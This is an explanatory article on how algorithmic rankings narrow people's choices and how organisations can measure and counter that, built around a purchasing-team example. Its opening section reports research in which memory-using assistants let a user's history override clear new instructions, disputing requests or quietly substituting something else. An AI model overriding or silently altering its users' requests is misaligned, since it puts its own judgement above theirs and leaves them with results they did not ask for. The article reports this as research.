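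Agents can also write general rules for themselves. After one late delivery, a purchasing agent might note that supplier B is unreliable for urgent orders and send all urgent orders to supplier A. Months later, it reviews its records, sees that A has handled every urgent order, and writes much the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Deleting the original note would leave the orders it had influenced in the records.

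Wang and colleagues tested an agent that keeps its records but writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. In eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, it had a higher success rate than the three other memory designs. The agent also learned which type of guidance worked best, so discarding old rules may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers found that earlier rules were associated with similar later ones, but this does not prove that one caused the other.

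Correcting such an agent in conversation may not be enough. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that repairing the stored memory was more effective at stopping errors from spreading than correcting the conversation alone, and that doing both almost eliminated them. If a buyer tells an assistant that B has become reliable, someone may also need to change the assistant's saved note.

Memory can interfere even with a clear instruction. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examined public reports and controlled tests of assistants that remember their users. Some assistants disputed or redirected new requests because of the person's history. When an assistant objected openly, people completed fewer tasks, but what they sent still matched their instructions. People still finished the task when an assistant quietly substituted something else, but the result matched their request less closely.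 A buyer who decides to try supplier B after a year of ordering from supplier A might therefore need to check that the order names B.

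## When a settled pattern helps and when it harms

A company that places 180 of its 200 orders in a year with supplier A may have a problem or may just have a good supplier. Habit, warehouse routines and a ranking that learns from past orders can sustain the pattern in either case. To tell which it is, the company has to compare what it would gain by choosing differently with what the change would cost.

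### The case for following the ranking

Following a good ranking saves time, about 33 hours a year if buyers skip a ten-minute check on each of the 200 orders. It also makes the outcome depend less on who handles the order. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that judges can notice things no database records, such as remorse, but that tiredness or a defendant's manner can also influence them. An algorithm has fewer facts to work with but may apply them more consistently. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that in one large US city, judges who received similar mixes of defendants released between just over 70 and more than 95 per cent of them. A purchasing team has the same problem if two buyers value punctuality differently and so send identical orders to different suppliers.

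A written rule is easier to audit than ten people's judgement. The bail algorithm in that city adds up fixed points for facts such as earlier arrests, so anyone with the file can recalculate a defendant's score. If a supplier ranking gives punctuality too much weight, the company can find the weight and correct it for every future order. If buyers relied on their own judgement instead, the company would have to discover each buyer's mistaken beliefs separately.

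The results are often better too, as in Zara's pilot test and the hotel study's estimates for letting the algorithm set prices. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse hires. They also cite one exception, in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

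### How judges did when they overrode an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges had to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases.

Defendants released by a lenient judge may commit more misconduct than those released by a strict one, even if the lenient judge is no worse at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

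That estimate requires outcomes nobody observed, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed. The court's rota assigned cases almost at random among the judges who might have been on duty, which helped to solve this problem. The researchers could therefore compare judges who had released different shares of similar groups of defendants below a given risk score.

Suppose that judges who released 80 per cent of such a group saw misconduct among 13 per cent of those released, and judges who released 90 per cent saw 13.5 per cent. A straight line through these figures reaches 14 per cent if everyone is released. This is the estimated result of the algorithm's policy, which would release everyone below the cut-off. The researchers repeated this calculation for many cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's results at each judge's release rate, then adjusted for chance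 variation in each judge's record.

An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error on that figure is nearly 28 points either way.

The method depends on extrapolating beyond what most judges did. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge, and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour by everyone else, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. Without random assignment, the same best and worst assumptions about all jailed defendants would have put the figure anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

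The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the rest, and for defendants with similar records, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

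Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so these differences were not just luck. But the estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise to tell which group each belonged in. A company with ten buyers and 200 orders would find it even harder to identify the buyers whose overrides it should encourage.

Algorithms do not always make better decisions than people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the Dane County trial, in which a judge saw algorithmic advice on only some cases. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge made mistakes. Following every recommendation would have led to more mistakes about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mainly because the system recommended cash bail for people who did not need it.

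Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies compared judges with algorithms. In the Dane County cases that the judge decided without seeing the system's advice, the system recommended cash bail in about 37 per cent and the judge imposed it in 25 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the system's recommendations with this harsher standard included, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared algorithms and judges at the same release rate. An algorithm can be good at ranking people by risk and still use the wrong threshold for its recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the wider evidence comparing algorithms with judges as mixed, and found little research on when overrides help.

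### What managers in Peru knew

Peru's environmental enforcement agency decides whether companies have broken environmental rules and what penalties they should pay. Its legal analysts work to deadlines, and the agency must drop any case that runs past its legal limit. In 2023, facing a large backlog, the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts and tested an algorithm for assigning cases. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports the results for 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

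The algorithm drew up a list of cases for every analyst, spreading the work evenly and accounting for which cases were close to expiring. The agency deleted these lists for a randomly chosen group of analysts and had managers share out the same cases as they saw fit. In the final sample, 39 analysts had managers' lists and 56 had the algorithm's.

Analysts with the algorithm's lists were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case by the end of the year, against an average completion rate of about 40 per cent. The evidence for this gap is only suggestive. If the lists had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have appeared about 7 per cent of the time. Without adjustments for the kinds of cases and analysts involved, the gap was also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

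The algorithm also suggested completion dates, which the agency displayed for a random selection of cases. Analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish a case on time when the date was displayed, although this result was no more certain. Analysts could ignore the dates, but the lists replaced the managers' choice. The trial therefore does not show how managers would have done with the algorithm's lists if they had been free to change them.

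Managers had information about their analysts that the algorithm lacked, such as who wrote well, who understood a particular industry and who was reliable under pressure. This would have been especially useful with so many new staff. Experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case when managers assigned the work, but only 3 points more likely when the algorithm did. Nearly all the fall in timely completion came from complex cases, which is consistent with the algorithm assigning them to the wrong people.

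Some of this knowledge was not private, because the agency's records included analysts' years of experience and a better algorithm could have used that information. The trial may also overstate how well managers do, because they had fewer analysts to think about than usual and could give each one more attention. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no clear difference in fines or in how often companies appealed, so the managers' analysts do not seem to have finished more cases by doing poorer work.

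The managers had more opportunity than the judges to add to what the algorithm provided. The judges mostly made up their minds from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, while the managers worked with their analysts every day. A buyer who visits suppliers' factories is more like the managers, and one who sees only the ranking and a price list is more like the judges.

### The argument that harmful lock-in is rare

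Economists disagree about how often people remain stuck with a worse option. In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argued that lasting effects of early choices are common but that avoidable harm from them is rare. They distinguished three kinds of path dependence, which can be applied to the purchasing team:

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree | An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm | A and B are equally good, and the team stays with the one it tried first |
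| Second-degree | The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time | The team builds its routines around A, and B later opens a cheaper factory |
| Third-degree | People know of a better option, or could find out, and moving to it is worth the cost, but they don't move | Someone knows that B would save more than the switch would cost, but orders still go to A |

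Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree path dependence as inefficient. They treat the cost of switching as a real cost like any other, so staying put is the right decision if that cost exceeds the benefit. If the benefit is larger, anyone who stands to gain has a reason to pay for the move.

In the earlier example, moving all the orders to B would save the company €3,000 a year but cost €500 in extra work at the start. B could take €500 off its first bills to win the business. Liebowitz and Margolis give the similar example of a landowner who subsidises the first firms to settle in a new location, expecting to charge higher rents once others follow.

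Liebowitz and Margolis also reject a favourite example of harmful lock-in, the victory of VHS over Sony's Betamax video recorders. Many writers, including Sydow and colleagues, treat Betamax as the better technology. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that reviewers found little difference in picture quality, and that VHS tapes could record for longer. Sony had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS overtook Betamax within months of going on sale there in 1977. If buyers preferred longer recordings, the market moved from the early leader to the better product.

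The argument is weaker inside an organisation. The company would keep the €2,500 saved by moving to B, while the buyer who proposed the move would do the extra work and take the blame for any late deliveries. The argument also assumes that somebody knows B is better or can easily find out. If the team has stopped ordering from B, it may have no recent evidence. B's sales staff may not know what the company pays A.

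Sydow and colleagues agree that a path-dependent pattern is not always harmful. It may form because it works, and it can give a company skills that competitors struggle to copy. But the company risks losing the ability to do anything else. When circumstances change, a pattern that used to help can begin to do harm. They call this a "rationality shift", and cite Polaroid and Kodak, which failed to keep up when photography became digital.

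The two sides partly disagree about what to count as harm. Liebowitz and Margolis would excuse a company that could not have foreseen the change and now finds it too expensive to switch. Sydow and colleagues see a problem as soon as the company can no longer respond, even if its current choice is still the best one. They also predict from their theory that an advantage of this kind will eventually become a disadvantage. Famous failures cannot show how often this happens, because companies whose routines kept working attract less attention.

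### A test for harmful narrowing

The purchasing team can use the same reasoning to decide whether to look for a better supplier. Let *g* be the saving per order if it finds one, *p* the chance that one exists, and *n* the number of orders still to come. The expected saving is *p* × *g* × *n*.

The search costs *s* whatever it turns up. Switching costs *k*, but the team pays this only if it finds a better supplier, so the expected cost of switching is *p* × *k*. Searching is worthwhile if:

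*p* × *g* × *n* > *s* + *p* × *k*

This assumes that a search would find any better supplier that exists, and that the saving would justify switching.

Suppose a team has 200 orders to come and a better supplier would save it €15 an order. A thorough search costs €600, and switching costs €500. The team might put the chance of a better supplier at 10 per cent if the market is stable and it recently compared all 20 suppliers, but at 50 per cent if factories have opened and paper prices have moved.

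| | Stable market | Changing market |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving | €300 | €1,500 |
| Cost of searching | €600 | €600 |
| Expected cost of switching | €50 | €250 |
| Expected result of a search | €350 loss | €650 gain |

The team should keep following the ranking in the stable market, even though nearly all its orders go to A, but the same concentration of orders is a reason to search for alternatives when the market is changing.

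A changing market does not always justify a search, because what the search finds can go out of date. If prices were likely to move again after 100 orders, the expected saving in the changing market would fall to €750, below the expected cost of €850. A stable market can justify a search if the benefit lasts long enough. Over five years and 1,000 orders, even a 10 per cent chance of finding a better supplier gives an expected saving of €1,500. But one search would be enough, and repeating it every year would waste money.

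The test also gives an estimate of how long to wait before searching again. With 200 orders to come, a search breaks even when the chance of a better supplier is 24 per cent. If a better supplier has a 10 per cent chance of appearing each quarter, the total chance passes 24 per cent after three quarters. If the quarterly chance is 1 per cent, that takes seven years.

Finding the figures, especially the chance of a better supplier, is harder than doing the arithmetic. But a rough range may be enough. In this example, the team only needs to know that the chance is well above 24 per cent, not whether it is 40 or 60 per cent.

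### What makes a pattern more dangerous

When the environment changes, a better option is more likely to exist and the team's past experience becomes less useful. For example, A's 180 deliveries last year are a poor guide to its prices after a rival opens a factory.

Delayed feedback reduces the savings from switching because fewer orders remain. If the team takes 100 orders to learn that B is better, only 100 remain that year. Moving to B would then save €1,500, or a net €1,000 after the €500 cost of switching, compared with a net €2,500 if the team had switched at the start.

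A system can also leave out goals that matter to the organisation. Angelova and colleagues could judge overrides by a single measure because the law gave bail judges a narrow goal. They warn that this would be harder in sentencing or university admissions, where people may properly pursue several goals and an algorithm often covers only some of them. An override that looks like a mistake when judged by the system's measure may serve a goal the system leaves out.

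The purchasing team's ranking, based on price and punctuality, may leave out the risk of depending on one factory. Suppose A's factory has a 2 per cent chance of a fire each year, and a company with no other supplier ready would lose €50,000. The average loss is €1,000 a year, or €5 an order. A might therefore stay at the top of the ranking even though B would remove that risk for €3 more per order.

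Errors are also more dangerous when many people share them. Suppose ten offices each choose a supplier with a 10 per cent chance of failing during the year. If they choose ten different suppliers, whose failures are unrelated, an average of one office a year loses its supplier, and the chance of all ten losing theirs in the same year is one in ten billion. If a shared ranking leads them all to the same supplier, the average is still one office a year, but the chance of all ten being left without packaging is 10 per cent. A shared ranking can also hide a smaller error, such as overrating A's prices, because no office buys elsewhere and finds that it could pay less.

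## How an organisation can detect the effect

A company needs more than its ordinary bookkeeping to tell whether the ranking has narrowed its buyers' choices. It can overpay supplier A on every order and still end the year with 200 punctual deliveries, 200 correct invoices and no complaints.

### What to record for each order

| What to record | Example from one order | What the company can work out |
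|---|---|---|
| Suppliers permitted | All 20 | Whether a rule or the buyer ruled a supplier out |
| Suppliers shown, in order | A, C, F, B and so on | How much position matters |
| Profiles opened | A and C | The consideration set |
| Recommendation | A | Whether the buyer overrode it |
| Choice | A | Each supplier's share of orders |
| Time taken | 40 seconds | Whether a check was possible |
| Reason given | "Knows our pallet size" | What the buyer knew that the system did not |

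A record of final choices doesn't show how unequally people examine their options. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found such unequal scrutiny among employers who use software to score job applicants. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who reads the applications marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The manager makes every decision, so only a log of opened applications would show which ones got any thought.

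Decision times can expose the most extreme cases. Over two months in 2022, doctors at the US insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims for payment after an algorithm had flagged them. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents seen by the news organisation ProPublica. Nobody can read a patient's file in that time. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its process let doctors reject claims without examining them. Decision times are harder to interpret for the purchasing team, because a buyer who accepts A in two seconds may have chosen it during a phone call that morning.

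The ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to log every override and the reason for it. But if a company asks buyers for a reason only when they override the supplier ranking, it makes overriding more work and doesn't learn why buyers accept the ranking. It could instead ask for a reason on a random tenth of all orders, whichever supplier the buyer picks.

### What a low override rate can mean

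In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in just under one case in 100, according to early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. This was mostly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of the local job centres called the scoring useless in their daily work, so a low rate of changes does not necessarily mean that staff approve of a system's results.

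Staff may override few recommendations because they accept them by default or because the system is excellent. If two offices each override ten of their 200 recommendations, their override rates can't distinguish these explanations. If an expert later works out which recommendations were wrong, the organisation can check whether each office overrode them.

| | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 40 |
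| Wrong recommendations overridden | 9 | 2 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 1 | 8 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of wrong recommendations overridden | 90% | 5% |

The first office has a good ranking and careful buyers. The second has a poor ranking, and its buyers override right and wrong recommendations equally often, as they would if they chose at random. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. An organisation cannot calculate either from the override rate alone.

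An organisation has no normal override rate to compare its own with. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode about 90 per cent of computer alerts, with individual studies ranging from 49 to 96 per cent. Those alerts interrupted people at work, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a buyer should reject a ranked list.

### Testing people with recommendations known to be wrong

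The company cannot fill in the second table from its delivery records, because they contain no outcomes for the recommendations that buyers rejected. Instead, an expert could review a random sample of accepted and overridden recommendations, or the company could plant some errors.

Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way. Software adds images of bombs, guns and knives to some pictures of passengers' bags, and managers count how many the security officers find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport found 88 per cent. At many airports, officers who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

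Such a test can overstate how well people would spot real errors. When 51 officers rated 600 of the airport's test images, they judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unrealistic scene. Officers may learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons. But officers in the study knew that every image was artificial, so they may notice fewer flaws at work. The tests also make threats appear more often than they otherwise would, and people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common.

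As a test, the purchasing team's software could occasionally rank first a supplier that does not make the required box, and stop the order if the buyer accepts. If buyers catch seven of ten such errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. The test would also reveal little about whether buyers catch subtler errors, such as a supplier that charges €15 too much.

Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, therefore counted errors that would have been unlikely without the system's input. It found automation bias of this kind at a rate of about 7 per cent.

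### Measuring how concentrated the orders are

The effective number of options summarises how widely a team spreads its choices. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

If four suppliers each get 25 per cent of the orders, the squares of their shares add up to 4 × 0.0625, or 0.25, and the effective number is 4. If the shares are 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent, the squares add up to 0.73 and the effective number is about 1.4. All four suppliers still receive orders, but the spread is closer to having one supplier than two equal ones.

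One supplier may deserve most of the orders, so the company has to compare that supplier's actual share with the share it would win on merit alone. To estimate the second share, the company could take a random sample of past orders, get quotations from several suppliers for each, remove the suppliers' names and ask someone who has not seen the ranking to choose.

| | A | B | C | Effective number |
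|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual orders | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.2 |
| Choices on merit, first company | 75% | 15% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Choices on merit, second company | 90% | 6% | 4% | 1.2 |

The two companies' actual orders are the same, but only the first is buying too much from A. Telling them apart requires a fairly large sample. If the reviewer picks A for 75 per cent of 50 orders, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so A's share on merit is probably below 90 per cent. With only 20 orders, the margin would be 19 points, which is too wide to rule out 90 per cent.

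The ranking's own scores would be a poor substitute for this review, because past orders may have influenced them. The effective number of suppliers also does not depend on which suppliers get the orders. A team that splits its orders equally between suppliers C and D scores 2, even if it should have split them between A and B.

The company should calculate the effective number of suppliers for each buyer as well as for the whole team. If ten buyers each use a different supplier, the effective number is 1 for each buyer and 10 for the team.

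### Four effects of repeated exposure

None of these measures shows whether long use of the ranking has changed how well people decide. To test this, Wang and Baiocchi compare people who face the same kind of decision at the same time but have different histories with the algorithm. Suppose a company has many buyers, and a blind review measures how often they choose the best supplier on their 150th order.

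| Label | First 149 orders | Order 150 | Chose the best supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Y*(never) | Without the ranking | Without | 60% |
| *Y*(first) | Without the ranking | With | 68% |
| *Y*(always) | With the ranking | With | 63% |
| *Y*(removed) | With the ranking | Without | 58% |

Each *Y* is the average result for everyone if they all had that history. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects:

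- Global effect = *Y*(always) − *Y*(never). This is the result of giving everyone the ranking on every order instead of never using it, here +3 points.
- Immediate effect = *Y*(first) − *Y*(never). This is the result of seeing the ranking for the first time, here +8 points.
- Habituation effect = *Y*(always) − *Y*(first), here −5 points.
- Skilling effect = *Y*(removed) − *Y*(never), here −2 points.

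The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects because *Y*(first) cancels out:

[*Y*(first) − *Y*(never)] + [*Y*(always) − *Y*(first)] = *Y*(always) − *Y*(never)

In the example, newcomers gain 8 points from the ranking, but long use removes 5 of those points for experienced buyers. A trial that compared only buyers who always had the ranking with buyers who never did would show the net gain of 3 points but not the two effects behind it. The organisation might then conclude that the ranking was mildly useful.

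The opposite pattern, with an immediate effect of −4 and a habituation effect of +7, would also give a global effect of +3, but in this case because people had learned to use a confusing tool. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that such a company should let people practise with the tool before they use it to make real decisions.

The same calculations can separate a change in the buyers from a change in the ranking's usefulness. Suppose the global effect was +8 points on the first order, before anyone could have formed a habit, and +3 on order 150. If a newcomer on order 150 still gains 8 points, habituation accounts for the whole 5-point drop. If a newcomer gains only 4, perhaps because prices have changed, 4 points of the drop come from the ranking becoming less useful and 1 from habituation.

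A negative habituation effect could mean that people accept bad recommendations or that they ignore good ones. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which, and planting errors in the recommendations would also help.

In all 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, someone saw the algorithm's advice more than once, but only the 51 mentioned earlier looked for such changes. The median trial had 89 participants making 28 decisions each, and three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases. The researchers used an AI tool to search for and screen papers, so they may have missed some trials, but one researcher checked the extracted data by hand.

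### A trial with staggered starts and stops

To measure all four effects, a company needs people with all four histories at the same time. Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge design creates this mix by starting and stopping the algorithm's help on different dates for different people. A version lasting four quarters has eight groups, and the company randomly assigns each buyer to one.

| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
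|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Ranking | Ranking | Ranking | Ranking |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start in 2 | – | Ranking | Ranking | Ranking |
| Start in 3 | – | – | Ranking | Ranking |
| Start in 4 | – | – | – | Ranking |
| Stop in 2 | Ranking | – | – | – |
| Stop in 3 | Ranking | Ranking | – | – |
| Stop in 4 | Ranking | Ranking | Ranking | – |

In quarter 3, the groups "always" and "stop in 4" have had the ranking throughout, while "never" and "start in 4" have never had it. The difference between these two pairs gives the global effect. Buyers in "start in 3" are seeing the ranking for the first time. Comparing them with buyers who have never had it gives the immediate effect, and comparing them with buyers who have always had it gives the habituation effect. Buyers in "stop in 3" have just lost the ranking, and comparing them with buyers who have never had it gives the skilling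 effect.

The design extends the one in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019), which staggers only the start of treatment. Wang and Baiocchi also calculate the group sizes that minimise the largest possible expected error.

A simpler trial would decide at random, for each order, whether the buyer sees the ranking. By order 150, every buyer would have seen it on roughly half of the earlier orders, so none would be new to it or have used it every time. The trial could not separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without extra assumptions about how people change.

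The simpler trial can also get the global effect wrong. Suppose buyers choose between two suppliers and the ranking is right 80 per cent of the time. Seeing the ranking makes buyers 10 percentage points more likely to choose the recommended supplier, and constant exposure eventually adds another 20 points. Each extra point of agreement with the ranking raises correct choices by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, so full use of the ranking raises them by 30 × 0.6 = 18 points. Buyers in the simpler trial have only half the exposure, so they gain only 10 of the extra 20 points. The trial therefore finds an effect of 20 × 0.6 = 12 points, which is a third too low.

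If people tire of the system's mistakes and start to ignore it, a trial that shows them only half of the recommendations will make the system look more useful than it would be in full use. People tire more slowly when they see fewer recommendations.

Raji and Liu point to a compromise that economists use, in which the share of cases that get the treatment also varies at random. Some buyers might see the ranking on a quarter of their orders and others on three-quarters. If the ranking influences the second group more on each order where it appears, the amount of exposure probably matters.

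The double wedge needs far more people than a purchasing team has. Four periods require eight groups, and one person per group would give almost no precision. The design also makes poor use of participants in the later periods, because the estimate of the global effect uses six of eight equally sized groups in quarter 2, four in quarter 3 and two in quarter 4.

Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who grew more likely to follow an algorithm the more they saw it. When constant exposure could raise agreement by 20 points, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment only in trials with more than about 175 people. When exposure added just 5 points, the double wedge needed about 3,700 people to be more accurate. A company that has few buyers and only wants to estimate the global effect would do better to give the ranking to a random half of its buyers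 for the whole trial.

If buyers influence each other, the company would have to assign whole offices to the timetable, and few companies have enough of them.

### Recording recommendations without showing them

In silent deployment, a system makes and stores recommendations during ordinary work without showing them to the people making the decisions. Hospitals use these silent trials to test AI models on new patients without affecting their care (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026).

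*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting a kidney blockage in infants. In development it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of sick and healthy patients and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the silent trial, where doctors did not see the model's output, it scored 0.50. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

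Silent deployment also provides a baseline for the purchasing team. In the first example, the ranking raised the top supplier's share of orders from 60 to 90 per cent. To find the 60 per cent figure, the company needs to record what the ranking would have recommended to similar buyers who could not see it.

With this baseline, the company can look more closely at the habituation effect of −5 points. Suppose newcomers to the ranking choose its top supplier on 80 per cent of orders, and experienced users on 90 per cent. The ranking has then changed the newcomers' choice on 20 per cent of orders and the experienced users' choice on 30 per cent. Wang and Baiocchi divide each group's overall gain by its share of changed choices:

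- Newcomers: 8 / 0.20 = 40 points per changed choice
- Experienced users: 3 / 0.30 = 10 points per changed choice

The experienced buyers change their minds more often but gain much less each time, which suggests that they have become less selective about when to follow the ranking. The calculation assumes that seeing the ranking never makes anyone reject a supplier they would otherwise have chosen.

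A silent trial cannot show how people will react to the recommendations, because staff don't see them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025, most of which reported technical measures of accuracy and said relatively little about how people would use the system. Doctors can check later whether an infant had a blocked kidney, whatever the model predicted, but a purchasing team gets no deliveries from a supplier its buyers passed over, so it can't check how that supplier would have performed.

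### Checks a small team can afford

A team that cannot run a large trial can still measure the effect of position by randomising the order of the top two suppliers when their scores are nearly equal, such as within half a point of each other. Suppose this happens on all 200 orders in a year, and the higher-scoring supplier wins 70 of the 100 orders where it is listed first and 40 of the 100 where it is listed second. The estimated position effect is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. An effect of 5 points would be too small to detect, because reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,500 orders, or more than seven years.

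Search engines use the same method on a larger scale. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, researchers shuffled neighbouring pairs of results in a search engine for academic articles and recorded 48,976 clicks in about three months. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes a variant that swaps the first result with one further down, so it can measure the effect of a larger move.

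*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) explains why Thumbtack, a website for hiring local professionals, swapped only one pair of neighbouring results in each list. Shuffling the whole list would have given customers visibly poor results. It might also have changed the behaviour the company wanted to measure, since people may stop trusting the order of a list that looks bad.

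Swapping the suppliers in first and second place reveals little about how rank affects a supplier in twelfth place. An organisation also cannot tell from such swaps alone whether buyers favour the top supplier from habit, to save effort or because they reasonably trust the ranking.

The company can also record the ranking but hide it until the buyer has chosen, on a random tenth of orders. Like switching the ranking off altogether, this can show that the pattern persists without the display, but not whether a learned bias or the warehouse's routines sustain it. It also cannot measure the skilling effect unless the company has similar buyers who never used the ranking.

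Comparing these unaided orders with the rest would not give the global effect either, because the same buyers see the ranking on nine orders out of ten. With only 20 unaided orders a year, the margin of error on any percentage could also be as large as 22 points, so the results are more useful as a warning than as a measurement.

Before the ranking appears, the company can also ask buyers to name two or three suppliers they would consider. The answers record only part of each buyer's consideration set, but they help show which acceptances the ranking influenced. If the ranking recommends A, a buyer who listed B and C but ordered from A was probably swayed by it, while a buyer who had already listed A may not have been.

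When the answer is a number, researchers can measure the change more finely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes experiments in which a person receives advice and decides what to do with it. One common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a buyer expects a delivery to take ten days but settles on seven after the system predicts five, the weight is (7 − 10) / (5 − 10), or 0.6. This means the buyer has moved 60 per cent of the way to the system's figure. Whether that was too far depends on how long the delivery takes.

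Asking buyers for their choice before they see the recommendation changes the behaviour the company is trying to measure. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied on AI advice less often when they had to decide before seeing it, though they preferred designs that did not require this. Buyers will therefore seem more independent on orders where the company asks first than on other orders. The company also can't use this method to detect influence that buyers have already absorbed. A buyer who has seen A at the top of the ranking for a year may list A first, and the company would mistake the ranking's influence for the buyer's own opinion.

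## How an organisation can keep other options open

A remedy works only if it addresses the reason buyers stay with supplier A. A promise not to punish overrides won't help a buyer who never opens another supplier's profile, and displaying more profiles won't help one who already knows that B is better but fears blame if B delivers late.

| What keeps buyers with A | Remedy | Best evidence so far |
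|---|---|---|
| Departing takes effort or risks blame | Equal effort and protected overrides | Models |
| | Redesigned or withheld recommendations | Online experiment, warehouse test |
| Buyers accept without checking | A first judgement before the recommendation | Laboratory and online experiments |
| | A system that sometimes gives no advice | Online experiment |
| The system learns only about suppliers it recommends | Exploratory orders | Estimates from past hiring records |
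| Buyers all follow the same pattern | Varied suggestions, separate shortlists, dated reviews | Models |

Of these, only the warehouse test comes from ordinary work, and its aim was to make workers follow the system more often.

### Making it safe to choose another supplier

Equal effort means ordering from any of the 20 suppliers takes as many clicks as ordering from the one at the top. If the software fills in the order form for A, it should do the same for B. This is easy to build but may not achieve much. Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation with a few words, but it still changed their decisions.

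To reduce the fear of blame, a company can promise to judge an override by the reason the buyer gave when placing the order, not by how the delivery turned out. In the earlier example, departing from the recommendation cost a buyer €60, of which €40 was fear of blame. If the promise removed all €40, the override rate would double from 20 to 40 per cent, and the company would gain €800 a year. Reading the reasons for all 80 overrides, at five minutes each, would take a manager about seven hours. The reason should be no longer than a sentence, because a long form would also discourage overrides.

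A promise to protect overrides also protects bad ones. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer. Merchants overrode a system's recommendations 71 per cent of the time, which reduced profitability by nearly 6 per cent. But their overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the system had little history to learn from. A purchasing team might therefore protect overrides that favour a new supplier or a recently opened factory, where buyers are likely to have information the system lacks.

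### Recommending only where it helps

A company can also change what the system recommends. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people follow a recommendation too often because they dread being wrong after going against it. The model implies that the system should give such a recommendation less often. If buyers hardly ever go against "order from A", the system should keep that message for clear cases and suggest B in some borderline cases where it would otherwise recommend A.

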